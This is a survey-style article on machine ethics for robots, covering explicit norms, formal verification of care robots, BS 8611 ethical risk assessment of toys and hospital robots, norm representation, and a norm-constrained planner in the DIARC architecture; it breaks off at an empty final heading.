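# Formal ethical reasoning and norm-following architectures in robots

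## What it means for a robot to reason about ethics

Machine ethics studies how to make machines behave acceptably towards people, and how far a machine could work out for itself what acceptable behaviour is. One branch concerns robots that use explicit norms. A norm here is a standard for what an agent must, may or must not do in a given situation. It is explicit if the robot's software contains it as a rule or formula and consults it before acting. Explicit norms can be analysed with logic, so a program can search them for contradictions and can sometimes prove that a given robot design follows them.

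A care robot in the home of a woman with mild cognitive and physical impairments is fetching ingredients for a pasta dish when it finds her lying on the kitchen floor. It asks whether it should call the emergency services, and she refuses. This hypothetical case is close to one that *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) works through for a real prototype, the ALMI robot, a mobile base with an arm. Calling anyway would override an adult's decision about her own body and home, but not calling could leave her on the floor for hours with a broken hip. Her refusal is also hard to interpret. *From Companion to Guardian* (Meng, Sandoval and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that many older people who owned an alarm pendant did not press it in a real emergency because they did not want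 to burden anyone.

### Safe, limited by design, or able to reason

A robot that is merely safe will stop before it bumps into her and move its arm slowly while it is near, but neither behaviour bears on the telephone call. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues argue more generally in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* that safe behaviour is essential but not sufficient, because free will, privacy and dignity are also at stake, particularly in homes and healthcare.

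Designers can go further and build ethical limits into the machine, as Meng and colleagues did with a commercial robot dog. Its software scans camera and microphone input for a sudden fall, a long time lying down, closed eyes or phrases such as "I fell". When the evidence passes a threshold, the dog stops, asks "Are you okay?" and starts a 60-second timer, or a 40- or 20-second one if the evidence is stronger. If the user says "okay", the episode ends. If the user says "help", the dog raises the alarm at once, and if the user says nothing, it raises the alarm when the time is up. The rules worked as written in 105 automated trials and in 25 staged physical trials with a researcher playing the user.

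The designers put a good deal of moral thought into those timers. For instance, lying still with closed eyes prompts the question but does not shorten the wait, because the person may just be asleep. The robot does none of this reasoning itself. Its speech interface recognises four commands (help, okay, stop and reset) and a short list of distress phrases. Suppose the woman on the floor tells the dog not to ring anyone because her daughter will be there in ten minutes. Her sentence is not on the list, so the timer keeps running and the alarm goes out. Saying "stop" would not help either, because it halts the dog's legs but not the timer or the alerts. The software has no way to represent a refusal or the reason a refusal might matter.

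A robot might have the rule that it must call for help when a person is on the floor, unless she refuses. If its sensors detect a person on the floor and she tells it not to call, its software combines these facts with the rule and derives that it must not call. The robot can later cite the rule and her refusal if a doctor or her daughter asks why it didn't call.

The philosopher James Moor named these differences. His *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) starts with ethical impact agents, whose actions have good or bad consequences, intended or not. One example is a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design, usually for safety or security. Examples are cash machines, which must pay out the right amount, and the devices that warn pilots of the ground. The robot dog is also an implicit ethical agent.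 Explicit ethical agents have general principles or rules and adjust them to the situation, so they act *from* ethics and not merely *according to* it. Full ethical agents, of which normal adult humans are the prime example, also have consciousness, intentionality and free will. Moor thought that robotics could aim for explicit agents and leave the question of full ones open. Researchers still use the explicit category, and *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents* (2026) applies it to machines that use one or more ethical theories in their situation, based on either knowledge or learning.

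The border between implicit and explicit is not sharp. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, concedes that the difference may sometimes be only a matter of degree. The robot dog illustrates this. Its decision policy is a set of explicit rules, and it logs the evidence behind each decision, but the rules lack ethical content. They refer to eyelids and body positions and have no term for assent.

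Scheutz argues in *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures* that built-in precautions work only in the situations the designers thought of. He imagines a warehouse robot that stops abruptly because a worker has come too close. The worker, who was about to dash past, runs into it, so the safety measure causes the injury. This is a fair argument against relying on precautions alone, but it supports explicit rules less than it may seem to, since somebody has to foresee the exceptions to those as well. Moor counts computers' lack of common-sense knowledge as probably the most serious objection to building robots that reason about ethics. He also separates the question of whether a robot can make a decision competently from the question of whether it should be the one to decide. A robot might be competent to make decisions about ambulances or about what a person should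 eat next, and people might still, with good reason, prefer to decide for themselves.

Machine ethics took shape as a field at a 2005 symposium in Arlington, Virginia, organised by Michael and Susan Anderson for AAAI, an American association for artificial intelligence research. The symposium's abstract contrasts machine ethics with computer ethics, which covers issues such as hacking and privacy and in which only humans do the ethical reasoning. The published contents list (AAAI, 2005) includes a paper by Moor on the nature and importance of machine ethics. It also includes "Toward Ethical Robots via Mechanized Deontic Logic", which refers to the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, so the idea of using a logic program to handle a robot's moral rules dates from the start of the field.

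### The parts of a robot, and where ethics can enter

Robot control systems vary, but most have similar parts. Perception turns camera images and sound into claims about the world, such as "there is a person on the floor". The robot stores these claims as beliefs, which may be wrong. A planner uses them to decide what to do, and motor control turns the decision into movements of wheels and joints. Bremner and colleagues divide planning and motor control into three layers. The top layer sets a goal (get the beer from the fridge), the middle one breaks it into tasks (go to the fridge, open the door), and the lowest breaks each task into motor actions (move forward, raise the arm).

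Some robots make decisions using a BDI agent, a program that chooses its plans based on explicitly represented beliefs, desires and intentions. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. In each cycle, the program updates its beliefs from new perceptions, selects a rule that fits its beliefs and goals, and carries out the rule. Because each choice comes from a rule and some beliefs, an engineer can later look up which rule and beliefs led to it.

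Motor control is mostly too low a level for ethical reasoning, since "raise the arm" is part of both handing someone a glass and hitting them. Bremner and colleagues place an extra ethical layer between tasks and actions. It evaluates the planner's proposed tasks and sends the most acceptable one on for execution. If all of them would have bad outcomes, it generates new ones, because a robot that can only veto tasks will stand by while someone walks into danger. Engineers can also verify a separate layer without verifying the rest of the robot. Scheutz and Malle, in *Think and Do the Right Thing* (2014), put their check in the component that executes a plan step by step. It compares each action with a list of impermissible ones and, if it finds a match, looks for an alternative. If there is no alternative, it can call a moral reasoning component, which may recommend overriding the prohibition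 because doing nothing would be worse.

Both arrangements depend on perception, which is the least developed part of the published systems. In *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, Dennis and Fisher (2018) surveyed the main implementations of the time and found a recurring split between a part that translates sensor data into logical statements and a part that judges them. In the case studies for the logic-based systems, the first part was either very simple or absent, with the researchers supplying the facts in the right form. Dennis and Fisher call this kind of difficulty practical rather than philosophical. Even if everyone agreed on what the robot should do for the woman on the floor, it would still have to establish in time, from a microphone signal, that she had refused.

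### Proofs, theorem provers and model checkers

A formal proof is a chain of steps from premises to a conclusion, in which a fixed rule of inference licenses each step. Here is a very small one, about a user named Ada:

1. If Ada is on the floor and has not refused help, the robot must call for help.
2. Ada is on the floor.
3. Ada has not refused help.
4. Therefore, the robot must call for help.

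One rule of inference joins lines 2 and 3 into a single statement. Another, which derives B from "if A then B" and A, yields line 4. The argument is *valid*. *Validity and Soundness*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines a valid argument as one whose form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. A valid argument is *sound* if its premises are also true. If the camera has mistaken a coat for Ada, the argument is still valid but not sound, and the robot calls an ambulance by mistake.

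Premises are *consistent* if they could all be true together. Scheutz and Malle describe an elder-care robot whose patient wakes in excruciating pain and asks for medication. The robot must keep her pain low, so it ought to give her the drug. But it must not give any drug without a remote supervisor's permission, and it cannot reach the supervisor because the connection is down, so it also ought not to give her the drug. These conflicting duties become a logical contradiction once a designer adds the principle that "ought" implies "can", under which nobody has a duty that they cannot carry out. Contradictions are dangerous in a reasoning program because in standard logic every statement follows from them. A robot with inconsistent premises could prove that it must give the drug, that it must not, and that it must do something unrelated, such as vacuum the stairs.

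A theorem prover is a program that searches for or checks proofs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Automated Reasoning*, the search starts from a set of assumptions and a conclusion and systematically applies rules of deduction until the program finds a proof, detects that there is none, or runs out of resources. Given lines 1 to 3 above, a prover would derive line 4 almost at once. Without line 3 it would find no proof, but that would not prove that the robot may leave Ada where she is. Running out of resources is serious when someone is lying on the floor. Scheutz and Malle warn that the search for a link between a planned state and a forbidden one may never terminate if no link exists. Designers therefore have to cap the search, and in 2014 it was not clear how best to do that.

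To verify a system by deduction, one writes a logical description of it, ψ, and proves that ψ implies the desired property φ. In model checking, one instead builds a model M that defines all the system's possible executions, and a program searches them for a violation of φ. If it finds none, φ holds in the model, written M ⊨ φ. If it finds one, it can return the sequence of events as a counterexample. Calinescu and colleagues demonstrate this on a version of the ALMI robot that, through an engineering oversight, is allowed to finish its current task before responding to an emergency. The rule allows four minutes between finding a person on the floor and calling for help. In the counterexample, the robot is fetching ingredients when the user falls. Three ticks of the model's clock pass before it abandons the errand, and two more before it gets her consent and calls, which is too late. A human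 tester might have staged falls for weeks without trying one during that errand.

Theorem provers and model checkers do not correct the premises they are given. The ALMI rule, as first written, prohibits the call when the user does not assent, and an unconscious person cannot assent. It validly follows that the robot must not call an ambulance for a woman who is unconscious on the floor. A theorem prover would confirm the inference, and a model checker given only that rule would pass a robot that left her there. Calinescu and colleagues close the gap by limiting the exception to responsive users, which means the robot must also be able to tell whether a user is responsive. Errors in factual premises can be harder to notice. If the camera misses the fall, the event "person on floor" never occurs in the software, so the rule is never triggered and the robot does not violate it.

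Bremner and colleagues write that, in an unpredictable world, verification cannot show that an agent always does the right thing, but it can show that its actions are "taken for the right reasons". Even this claim is generous, because the reasons are right only by the code of ethics that someone gave the robot. They verified their own robot against Asimov's three laws of robotics, which they chose because the laws are well known and simple, and whose shortcomings they call obvious.

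### Design, runtime check and proof

Engineers can address the case of the woman on the floor in three ways. During design, they can list the ways the robot could wrong someone (ethical risk assessment) and build in limits such as the robot dog's timers. They can also add a check that operates while the robot runs. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, added one to a humanoid robot that coaches diabetic patients in a rehabilitation scenario. Under one of its nine rules, the robot encourages a patient who has done too few repetitions, but if it has already encouraged him, it asks what he would like to do. In simulation and on a real robot, the check kept the robot to its rules with negligible delay. Finally, engineers can prove properties of the robot's behavior before switching it on, as with the model checker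 and the late call. The process that Calinescu and colleagues propose for ALMI uses all three methods. A runtime check responds to the robot's actual situation, but only as its sensors detect it. A proof can cover every run of a model, including runs that nobody would have thought to test, but it doesn't cover anything the model leaves out.

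## Finding ethical hazards before a robot is built

Engineers can't write a rule against deceiving patients, or prove that a robot obeys it, until someone notices that the robot might deceive patients. Safety engineers have long had procedures for examining a design, listing what could go wrong and deciding what to change. Over the past ten years, some roboticists have applied these procedures to harms other than injury.

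### Harm, hazard and risk

The usual definitions of ethical harm, hazard and risk come from BS 8611, a guide to ethical robot design from the British Standards Institution (BSI). *Ethical Risk Assessment for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) quotes them. An ethical harm is anything likely to damage people's psychological well-being, or the well-being of society and the environment. An ethical hazard is a potential source of such harm. An ethical risk is the probability that the harm occurs, given how often and how severely people encounter the hazard. If a care robot talks as though it had feelings, the hazard is deception. The harm might be the distress of a lonely man who learns that the robot was never fond of him, and the risk depends on how often he hears such talk and how seriously he takes it.

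According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), the safety standard for personal care robots, ISO 13482, covers hazards such as battery charging, the robot's motion, wrong autonomous decisions and people failing to notice the robot, but no ethical hazards. Physical and ethical hazards overlap, however. *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), the first edition of BSI's guide to the ethical design of robots, treats most physical hazards as psychological ones too, because they cause fear and stress. A self-driving car that narrowly misses a pedestrian, for example, still does him this kind of harm. Many other ethical hazards have no physical side. A robot across the room can film a patient undressing without breaching any limit on speed or force.

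### BS 8611

BSI published the first edition of BS 8611 in April 2016, and Winfield and colleagues think it was almost certainly the world's first explicitly ethical standard in robotics. In *Ethical Standards in robotics and AI*, Winfield (2019) counted three sets of ethical principles for robots and AI from Asimov's laws to the end of 2016, and 22 more from then until 2019. An engineer cannot do much with a principle such as "do no harm", and Winfield sees standards as the step between principles and regulation.

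The 2016 edition centres on a table of 20 ethical hazards in four groups. The societal group includes loss of trust, deception, loss of privacy, addiction to robots and lost jobs. The application group includes misuse and a learning robot that exceeds its remit. The commercial and financial group includes unequal access and lack of informed consent, and the last group is environmental. Each row lists a hazard, a risk, a mitigation, a comment and a way to check that the mitigation works. A trade-press guide, *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017), reproduces one row. The hazard is a robot's inappropriate "trust" of a human, the risk is malign or inadequate human control, and the mitigation is a "model of appropriate human control", which engineers are to check through software verification and expert guidance. The row does not specify what appropriate control would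 be, which is the difficult part.

BS 8611 is guidance. Its foreword rules out quoting it as a specification or code of practice, and a manufacturer cannot claim to comply with it. One of its general principles is that a robot's ethical risk should not be higher than that of a human operator performing the same action. This comparison works well enough for the risk of dropping a patient, but it is an odd test for a robot that tells a child "I like you", because a human childminder who says so usually means it.

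BSI withdrew the first edition of BS 8611 in March 2023 and replaced it with a second. In the revision notice, *BS 8611 Robots and robotic devices*, BSI explains that new types of robot had appeared, with new ethical hazards. BSI also warns that the proposed mitigations may not be sufficient for all scenarios. The revision changed the table of hazards, the clause of ethical guidelines and the clause on verification and validation (BSI, 2023). The guide now covers a robot's whole lifecycle. These summaries do not name the hazards that BSI added. In *EHAZOP*, Menon, Rainer and colleagues (2024) matched the hazards of a home robot to the 2023 table. Two of their matches, loss of human autonomy and loss of human control, do not appear under those names in the 2016 table, so they may be additions.

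IEEE 7000, which the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers published in 2021, starts from values instead of hazards. Its users ask the people a system will affect what matters to them, rank the answers and derive design requirements.

### A robot teddy bear

Ethical risk assessment has the same three stages as a safety assessment. The team identifies the hazards, judges how likely and how acceptable the resulting harm would be, and decides what to change. It repeats these stages as the product develops. *RoboTed* (Winfield and Winkle, 2020) works through them for an imaginary toy, and Winfield and colleagues later extended the paper. RoboTed is a teddy bear with cameras for eyes, motorised limbs for crawling and an internet connection to a chatbot. It learns its owner's face and name, tells stories, sings and responds to hugs. In child-minder mode, parents can watch, listen and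 speak through it remotely.

Winfield and Winkle found 13 hazards and rated each one high (H), medium (M) or low (L).

| Hazard | Level | Design change |
|---|---|---|
| People trip over the crawling bear | M | Audible crawling sound |
| Battery overheats | M | Lower-risk batteries than lithium-ion |
| Child plays obsessively | M | A "RoboTed needs to sleep now" function |
| Child believes the bear has feelings for her | M | Chatbot avoids language that suggests feelings |
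| Child cannot tell which mode the bear is in | H | Notice when child-minder mode starts; parents speak in their own voices |
| Parents rely on child-minder mode | H | Remove the mode |
| Child finds the bear eerily lifelike | L | Cartoon voice; early trials with children |
| Hackers take control | H | Strong encryption and passwords |
| Thieves steal recordings of the child | M | Immediate, auditable deletion |
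| Nobody can reconstruct an accident | H | Secure data logger inside the bear |
| Unsustainable materials | M | Sustainable fur; less plastic |
| Faults that nobody can repair | M | Replaceable parts, especially the battery |
| Bears end up in landfill | M | Parts that are easy to recycle |

Child-minder mode causes the most problems. A child who thinks she is alone with her bear may tell it a secret while her parents are listening. She may also tell it something she wants her parents to know but is too embarrassed to say to them directly, when nobody is listening. Using the parents' real voices would help with both problems. But Winfield and Winkle thought the danger of parents leaving a child in the care of a toy was so great that the mode should be removed, which would make the change of voice unnecessary.

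The table also includes two measures that conflict. The designers would delete the child's data as soon as the bear has used it, to protect her privacy, but they would keep a log of the bear's actions and responses so that investigators could use it after an accident. Winfield and Winkle propose to store only the last few hours of the log, inside the toy. That is a sensible compromise, but the bear's recorded answers reveal a good deal about what the child said. In the assessment, the team works through the hazards one at a time and has no stage for checking the changes against one another.

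### A real toy and a hospital robot

Winfield and colleagues then assessed Purrble, a plush animal already on sale that helps children calm down. Purrble vibrates like a racing heart, and the vibration slows as the child strokes it. The software is little more than a counter that gains a point when someone touches the toy's back and loses 20 when someone turns it upside down. Purrble has no network connection and stores no data, so it presented no privacy or security hazards. Seven of its 12 hazards were psychological, and several of them came more from the toy's place in a child's life than from anything it does. Classmates might take it as a sign of mental illness and bully its owner. A child might come to depend on it so much that a flat battery makes her more anxious than if she had never had the toy. The team suggested a battery indicator, limits on playing time, and fur that parents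 can remove and wash.

The 12 hazards listed for Purrble include a child feeling responsible for the toy but not deception, which seems to be an omission. People who play with Purrble attribute emotions to it even though it has no language. This is intended, since adults present the toy to the child as an anxious creature that needs soothing. The remedy proposed for deception in RoboTed, which was to stop the chatbot talking about feelings, is therefore probably too weak. Two members of the team had published the research behind Purrble's design, but it is unclear whether this explains the omission.

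In *Ethical assessment of a hospital disinfection robot*, McGinn, Scott and colleagues (2023) used the method on a robot that was about to enter the radiology department of a European hospital. They started with an ethics canvas, a worksheet for brainstorming about how a technology will affect people. It produced 49 ways in which the robot was likely to affect key stakeholders, not necessarily for the worse, and 11 ways in which failure or misuse could affect the hospital's service. The team drew eight mitigations from these. A risk assessment based on BS 8611 then identified nine risks with a high likelihood and led to eight further mitigations, so a team that stopped after the canvas would have missed half of the mitigations. McGinn and colleagues conclude that the two tools complement each other.

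### Asking "what if" with guide words

BS 8611 lists hazards but gives little advice on finding new ones. Menon and colleagues proposed EHAZOP, a method that adapts HAZOP (hazard and operability analysis) from industrial safety. Engineers using HAZOP on a chemical plant go through the design pipe by pipe and ask what would happen if there were more flow than intended, less, or none.

An EHAZOP session requires a robot, a short description of its functions and a group of people, who need no technical training. The group combines one function, such as reminding the user to take her medication, with one of seven guide words: more, less, early, late, opposite, in addition and never. For example, they might consider a robot that gives the reminder earlier than the user expects, or never gives it. They think of situations in which this would cause someone ethical harm, and the organisers record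 each hazard with the situation that led to it. The group can also apply the words to the robot's body or its degree of autonomy. The comparison is always with what the user expects, so even a robot that meets its specification can be hazardous.

Menon and colleagues tried the method on Ari, a humanoid robot with a touchscreen. Ari had three functions: a medication reminder, an offer to set up a video call when the user seems lonely, and a suggestion to stretch when she has not moved for a while. They did not have time to analyse the medication reminder. When the participants applied "more" to the video calls, they first raised predictable hazards such as loss of privacy. After longer discussion, they imagined a user who is not lonely, but whom Ari prompts so persistently that she starts to doubt her own feelings. They called this hazard "erosion of confidence", and BS 8611 does not include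 it. Their other new hazard was that a robot that offers company only as a remedy for a bad mood might change what socialising means to the user.

The session produced 21 entries, but many hazards recur across functions. Eleven are distinct if inappropriate trust counts as deception, though the participants disagreed about whether it should. All five participants liked the method and said they would use it again. This is weak evidence because they were also the paper's authors, and Menon and colleagues acknowledge that this may have introduced bias.

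In the follow-up, *X-HAZOP*, Menon, Rainer and colleagues (2025) asked 13 school pupils aged 13 to 17 to assess the same three functions on a smaller robot, Pepper. The pupils were quicker than the researchers to notice that a robot that keeps suggesting exercise or company ignores the value some cultures place on stillness and silence. They also identified a new hazard, cultural flattening, in which a user gradually loses touch with her own culture because the robot's prompts assume a different one. Of the pupils who answered the question, 75% believed they would have missed at least one hazard without the method. One hazard they named was lack of privacy, which most of the researchers thought they could have found unaided. The guide words may therefore help beginners more than experts, but nobody has measured this, since neither trial included a group that worked without them.

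### Would another team find the same hazards?

Winfield and colleagues admit that ethical risk assessment is subjective and may not expose every risk. There is no agreed measure of over-trust, or of when a child has become too dependent on a toy, so the team assigned the risk levels in their tables by judgement. It is also unclear what the levels measure, because in the 2020 paper they stand for likelihood, yet Winfield and Winkle justify removing child-minder mode partly by the gravity of the consequences. Since each level is a single letter, it cannot show whether a harm is unlikely but severe or frequent but minor.

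Hospitals have examined a related safety method, failure mode and effects analysis, in which a team lists the ways a procedure can fail and scores each for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. In a study of lung radiotherapy at a British centre, *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, staff first scored 34 possible failures individually. For half of the failures, their scores differed by more than five points on at least one ten-point scale. The staff then met and agreed on final scores, but another meeting might have produced different scores.

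Another study, *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, compared hospital teams' analyses of the use of two antibiotics with the hospital trust's incident records. The teams did not list omitted doses, the failure staff reported most often. They also scored severity and probability much higher than the records suggested. Staff do not report every incident, so the high scores may be partly right, but underreporting does not easily explain the omission. Ethical assessors are in a worse position because they have no comparable record of humiliated or deceived users to check their lists against.

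None of the robot studies had two independent teams assess the same robot with the same method. The closest thing to such a test is a German project to develop a robot arm that helps nurses turn and hold bedridden patients. *Implementing ethical aspects in the development of a robotic system* (2022) describes how the researchers, guided by BS 8611, consulted 16 nurses in focus groups and eight patients and relatives in interviews.

 

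The nurses prioritised safety and the extra effort of operating the machine. Six of the eight patients and relatives brought up staffing, including the worry that the robot might count as a member of staff. Neither group mentioned that the robot might fail to locate a black patient's leg because of his skin colour, a risk the researchers derived from the literature. Nobody brought up the environment either, so the researchers added it themselves. The comparison is not entirely fair, since the nurses had two-hour sessions and the patients and relatives got one question within a short interview, but the list clearly depended on who was asked.

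Defenders of the method accept this and conclude that more kinds of people should take part. Winfield and colleagues want design teams to consult users of different ages, genders and ethnic backgrounds, with help from psychologists and social scientists, and to repeat the assessment as the product changes. Menon and colleagues add that development teams without a standard process often resort to "best guess" methods, so the method should be compared with guesswork rather than with a complete list of hazards. This is a good defence of the method as a way of finding hazards, since a team that spots the problem with child-minder mode has gained something even if it overlooks others.

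Ethical risk assessment is less convincing as a way to rank hazards than as a way to find them. Ranking hardly mattered for RoboTed, because every hazard led to a design change, including the one rated low. It would matter to a company that could afford only half of the changes, and Winfield and colleagues leave open whether a manufacturer that made them all could earn an adequate return. *Robot Accident Investigation* describes ethical risk assessment as the opposite face of accident investigation. If robots carried data loggers like RoboTed's, investigators could compare what a team had predicted with what went wrong, which might eventually improve the rankings.

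### From a hazard to a rule

The manufacturer makes most of RoboTed's design changes, such as the choice of batteries and fur, and these leave the robot nothing to reason about. The sleep function is different, because the bear's software would have to decide when to use it. The hazard "Child plays obsessively" does not specify how many minutes are too many, whether the bear may stop in the middle of a story, or what it should do if the child is ill and clinging to it. A usable rule might be that after an hour of play the bear announces that it needs to sleep, unless the child is distressed. This rule has a trigger, an action and an exception, like SLEEC rules, which offer one route from principle to requirement. Someone would still have to justify the one-hour limit, and the bear would have to be able to detect distress.

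As well as listing risks, the German researchers turned each one into a requirement and assigned it a method of checking. One requirement was that the robot should cope equally well with male and female voices, different accents and different skin colours. Engineers can test that, but the robot could not use it to decide what to do for a particular patient, because it describes performance across many patients.

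The 2016 edition of BS 8611 acknowledges that assessing a robot for its intended use requires a precise ethical specification, which may be hard to obtain, and that different users may reach different verdicts on the same robot. A list of hazards also does not settle what to do when avoiding one means accepting another. In the case of the woman on the kitchen floor who refuses an ambulance, an assessor would correctly list loss of autonomy if the robot calls anyway and an untreated injury if it does not, but the list would not settle whether the robot should call.

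## What a norm is, and how robots represent and follow norms

A nurse who found the woman on the kitchen floor would know roughly what people expect of a nurse when an adult refuses an ambulance, and how strongly they expect it. She would rely on that knowledge rather than consult a list of hazards. Several research groups have tried to give robots such knowledge, which required them to decide what a norm is.

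*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm as an instruction to perform or not perform an action in a certain context, provided that enough members of a community (i) follow the instruction and (ii) demand that others follow it. Condition (ii) separates norms from preferences and habits. For example, customers in a café demand that others queue, but the many people who put milk in their coffee don't demand that others do the same. A goal is a state that an agent is trying to bring about, such as having a coffee. A norm may limit how the agent pursues a goal or give it a new one. Values such as fairness and dignity are broader than norms because they apply to many actions in many contexts.

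Laws overlap with norms, but a law comes from an authority and stays in force even if everyone ignores it. A speed limit that no driver obeys, or expects others to obey, is a law but not a norm under this definition. Queueing for coffee is a norm even though no law requires it.

This sense of "norm" is stricter than the usual one in robotics, which does not require a community that follows and demands the norm. To comply with a norm in the strict sense, an agent has to follow the instruction *because* others follow it and demand it. A robot programmed never to take photographs in a washroom does not comply in this sense, because its software contains the instruction but no information about who cares whether it is followed. The missing information makes little difference until the norm changes or conflicts with another one.

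### What norms require of memory and planning

Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2015), in *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, attribute four properties to the human norm system. People learn norms flexibly, even though norms share a general logical format. They store norms in a structured form, activate them according to context, and update them continually. Malle's later papers work out what a robot would need in order to do the same.

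It would need a format that holds more than a bare instruction. Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, write a norm as

N = ⟨S, C, A, D_f, P⟩

where S is the community, C the context and A the action. D prescribes, permits or prohibits the action with force f, and P is the extent to which the community complies. Force can run from −1 for the strongest prohibitions, through 0 for permissions, to +1 for the strongest prescriptions. "Do not call an ambulance against a competent adult's wishes" might have a force of −0.8, and "get help for an injured person" a force of +0.9. (These two values are made up.) The robot has to store force and compliance separately because they can come apart. When a norm is dying out, people may go on demanding behaviour that few of them still practise.

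The robot also has to know where it is, because many norms depend on the setting. Malle and colleagues showed 80 people pictures of scenes such as a library, a beach and a restaurant, and gave them a minute per picture to type what one is supposed to do there, or what one is not allowed to do. For each of eight scenes, they kept the ten most common answers of each type. Of the 80 prescriptions, 70 appeared for only one scene, as did 37 of the 80 prohibitions. The task probably exaggerates how specific norms are, since someone with a minute to describe a library will type "be quiet" and leave out "don't hit anyone". In a follow-up, 100 people judged ready-made lists and accepted more than 90% of the prescriptions that belonged to a scene, but also about half of those from other scenes.

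A robot might activate the right norms in two ways. It could identify the whole scene and then retrieve the norms for it, or it could respond to single features and rely on the right ones occurring together. In the second case, someone else's phone on a table would activate the norm against picking it up. Either way, the robot needs good perception, because context includes the time of day, the event, who is present and the robot's own role. In 2019, Malle and colleagues thought that artificial agents could not recognise such relations, and suggested limiting robots to places with few contexts, such as a nursing home.

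One proposal is to store a robot's norms in a network, with the most widely shared norms at its core and links between norms that tend to become active together. This structure would help the robot work out where it is. If a few objects in a room activate two norms that usually occur together in libraries, the robot has evidence that it is in a library and can look for more. The benefit to robots is hypothetical, and so is the account of human norms it is based on, since little is known about how human norm networks are organised.

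In the planner, prescriptions create goals, and the force of each prescription sets its goal's priority. Permissions leave existing goals in place. Prohibitions stop the robot from pursuing a goal when the route to it involves a forbidden action or outcome. Comparing every possible route with every prohibition would soon take too much computation, so Malle and colleagues suggest comparing a new goal with the much shorter list of prescriptions for the context. If the goal is not on the list, the robot can ask about it ("This goal is not among my duties…"). Such a robot would be cautious but tiresome, because people ask for many harmless things that no prescription covers.

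Learning norms is the hardest requirement. On a hot day at the beach, many people eat ice cream and many people queue for it, but only the queueing is a norm. An observer can tell because people queue even though waiting is inconvenient, and because they scold anyone who pushes in. Prohibitions are harder to observe because obeying them produces no visible behavior and earns no praise. A robot that learned by trial and error would have to break prohibitions to discover them. Malle and colleagues therefore recommend giving the robot a starting set of norms that it can revise. Their 2020 paper describes a process that was still mostly a plan. Designers would compile the starting set from surveys, training manuals and interviews. The software would then propose actions in a game, and human players would correct it. The last stage would use a physical robot.

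### Do people hold robots to the same norms?

A survey of what people should do may not reveal what robots should do. For *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (2015), Malle, Scheutz and colleagues ran two online experiments with 316 participants in total. They compared how participants judged a human and a robot in a version of the trolley problem, where the agent can save four people by sacrificing one. Participants had a stronger expectation that the robot should make the sacrifice, and they blamed the robot more than the human for doing nothing. They generally considered the sacrifice permissible for a human, yet blamed the human more for making it than for doing nothing.

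The asymmetry later reappeared among Japanese participants, who judged a robot more harshly than a human for failing to act. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) cites a conclusion drawn from more than 80 randomised experiments, that people judge machines by outcomes and humans more by intentions. Its own finding is that people judge machines more as they judge humans when the machines seem to have more agency, so the difference may shrink as robots become more capable.

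*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports contrary evidence. Participants blamed agents who violated a norm more than agents who conformed to it, and the effect was the same for humans and machines. The two results may be compatible, because people could blame humans and robots equally for breaking a norm while disagreeing, in a dilemma, about which norm each ought to follow.

If the 2015 result holds, the designers of a norm-following robot have a problem with their data. The formula ⟨S, C, A, D_f, P⟩ does not include the kind of agent, although a designer could treat "the agent is a robot" as part of the context. Compliance is harder to measure, because there are too few robots in hospitals and homes for anyone to observe what they normally do there. Even a clear majority view would show only whom people would blame, not that a robot ought to sacrifice someone.

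### Following one command through DIARC

DIARC (Distributed, Integrated, Affect, Reflection, Cognition) is a robot architecture from Scheutz's group at Tufts University. It is the robot half of a joint project with researchers who work on theorem provers. Its components run as separate programs, and each registers the actions it makes available, such as saying words or moving the robot's body. A Goal Manager ranks the robot's goals and selects actions to achieve them. In earlier versions, designers gave it a list of forbidden actions and states, and it never took a forbidden action or one known to lead directly to a forbidden state. But the list applied in every context, and the Goal Manager checked only the immediate action.

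In *An Integrated Approach to Context-Sensitive Moral Cognition in Robot Cognitive Architectures*, Jackson, Li and colleagues (2021) dealt with both limits by connecting DIARC to a place recogniser and a task planner. In their test scenario, a robot moves around a university building and is told to "report occupants" in each room.

Speech recognition turns a spoken command into text, and a parser turns the text into a logical expression. Other components work out which people or places the words refer to and what the speaker intends, so a polite hint can count as a command. The result is a goal state in which the robot has reported the occupants. Meanwhile, a laser scanner measures the robot's surroundings in all directions, and the place recogniser labels them as a corridor, lab, washroom or study room. The Goal Manager sends the planner the goal, the current place (for example, `in(washroom)`)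 and the available actions. The robot must take a picture before it can report the occupants, and it must make a noise to get people's attention before it can take the picture.

The planner treats a norm as a constraint on every step k of the plan:

C ⇒ forbidden(x) ≡ ∀k ¬(C⟨k⟩ ∧ x⟨k⟩)

A prohibition rules out any plan with a step at which the context C and the forbidden thing x both hold. An obligation rules out any plan with a step at which C holds but the required thing x does not. The scenario has one norm, which forbids taking a picture in the washroom. The planner combines the goal, the actions and the norm into a large logical formula, and a solver searches for a plan that satisfies it.

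The solver found the three-step plan for the corridor, the lab and the study room. No such plan exists for the washroom, so the solver returned an *unsatisfiable core*, a minimal set of conditions that cannot all hold together. The core showed that taking a picture is incompatible with being in the washroom. The robot could give this reason for refusing to the person who issued the command. The older Goal Manager might have made the noise first, since no norm forbids it, and reached the prohibited step only when everyone in the washroom was looking at the robot.

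The test was small and used a Clearpath Husky, a wheeled robot without arms. Because of the COVID-19 pandemic, the researchers replayed previously recorded laser data. The system computed plans but did not carry them out, and it did not yet express its refusal in words. The norm is also cruder than the one people have in mind, because it depends on the robot's location. A robot in the corridor could photograph the washroom through an open door without violating the norm.

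### Vague norms and changing norms

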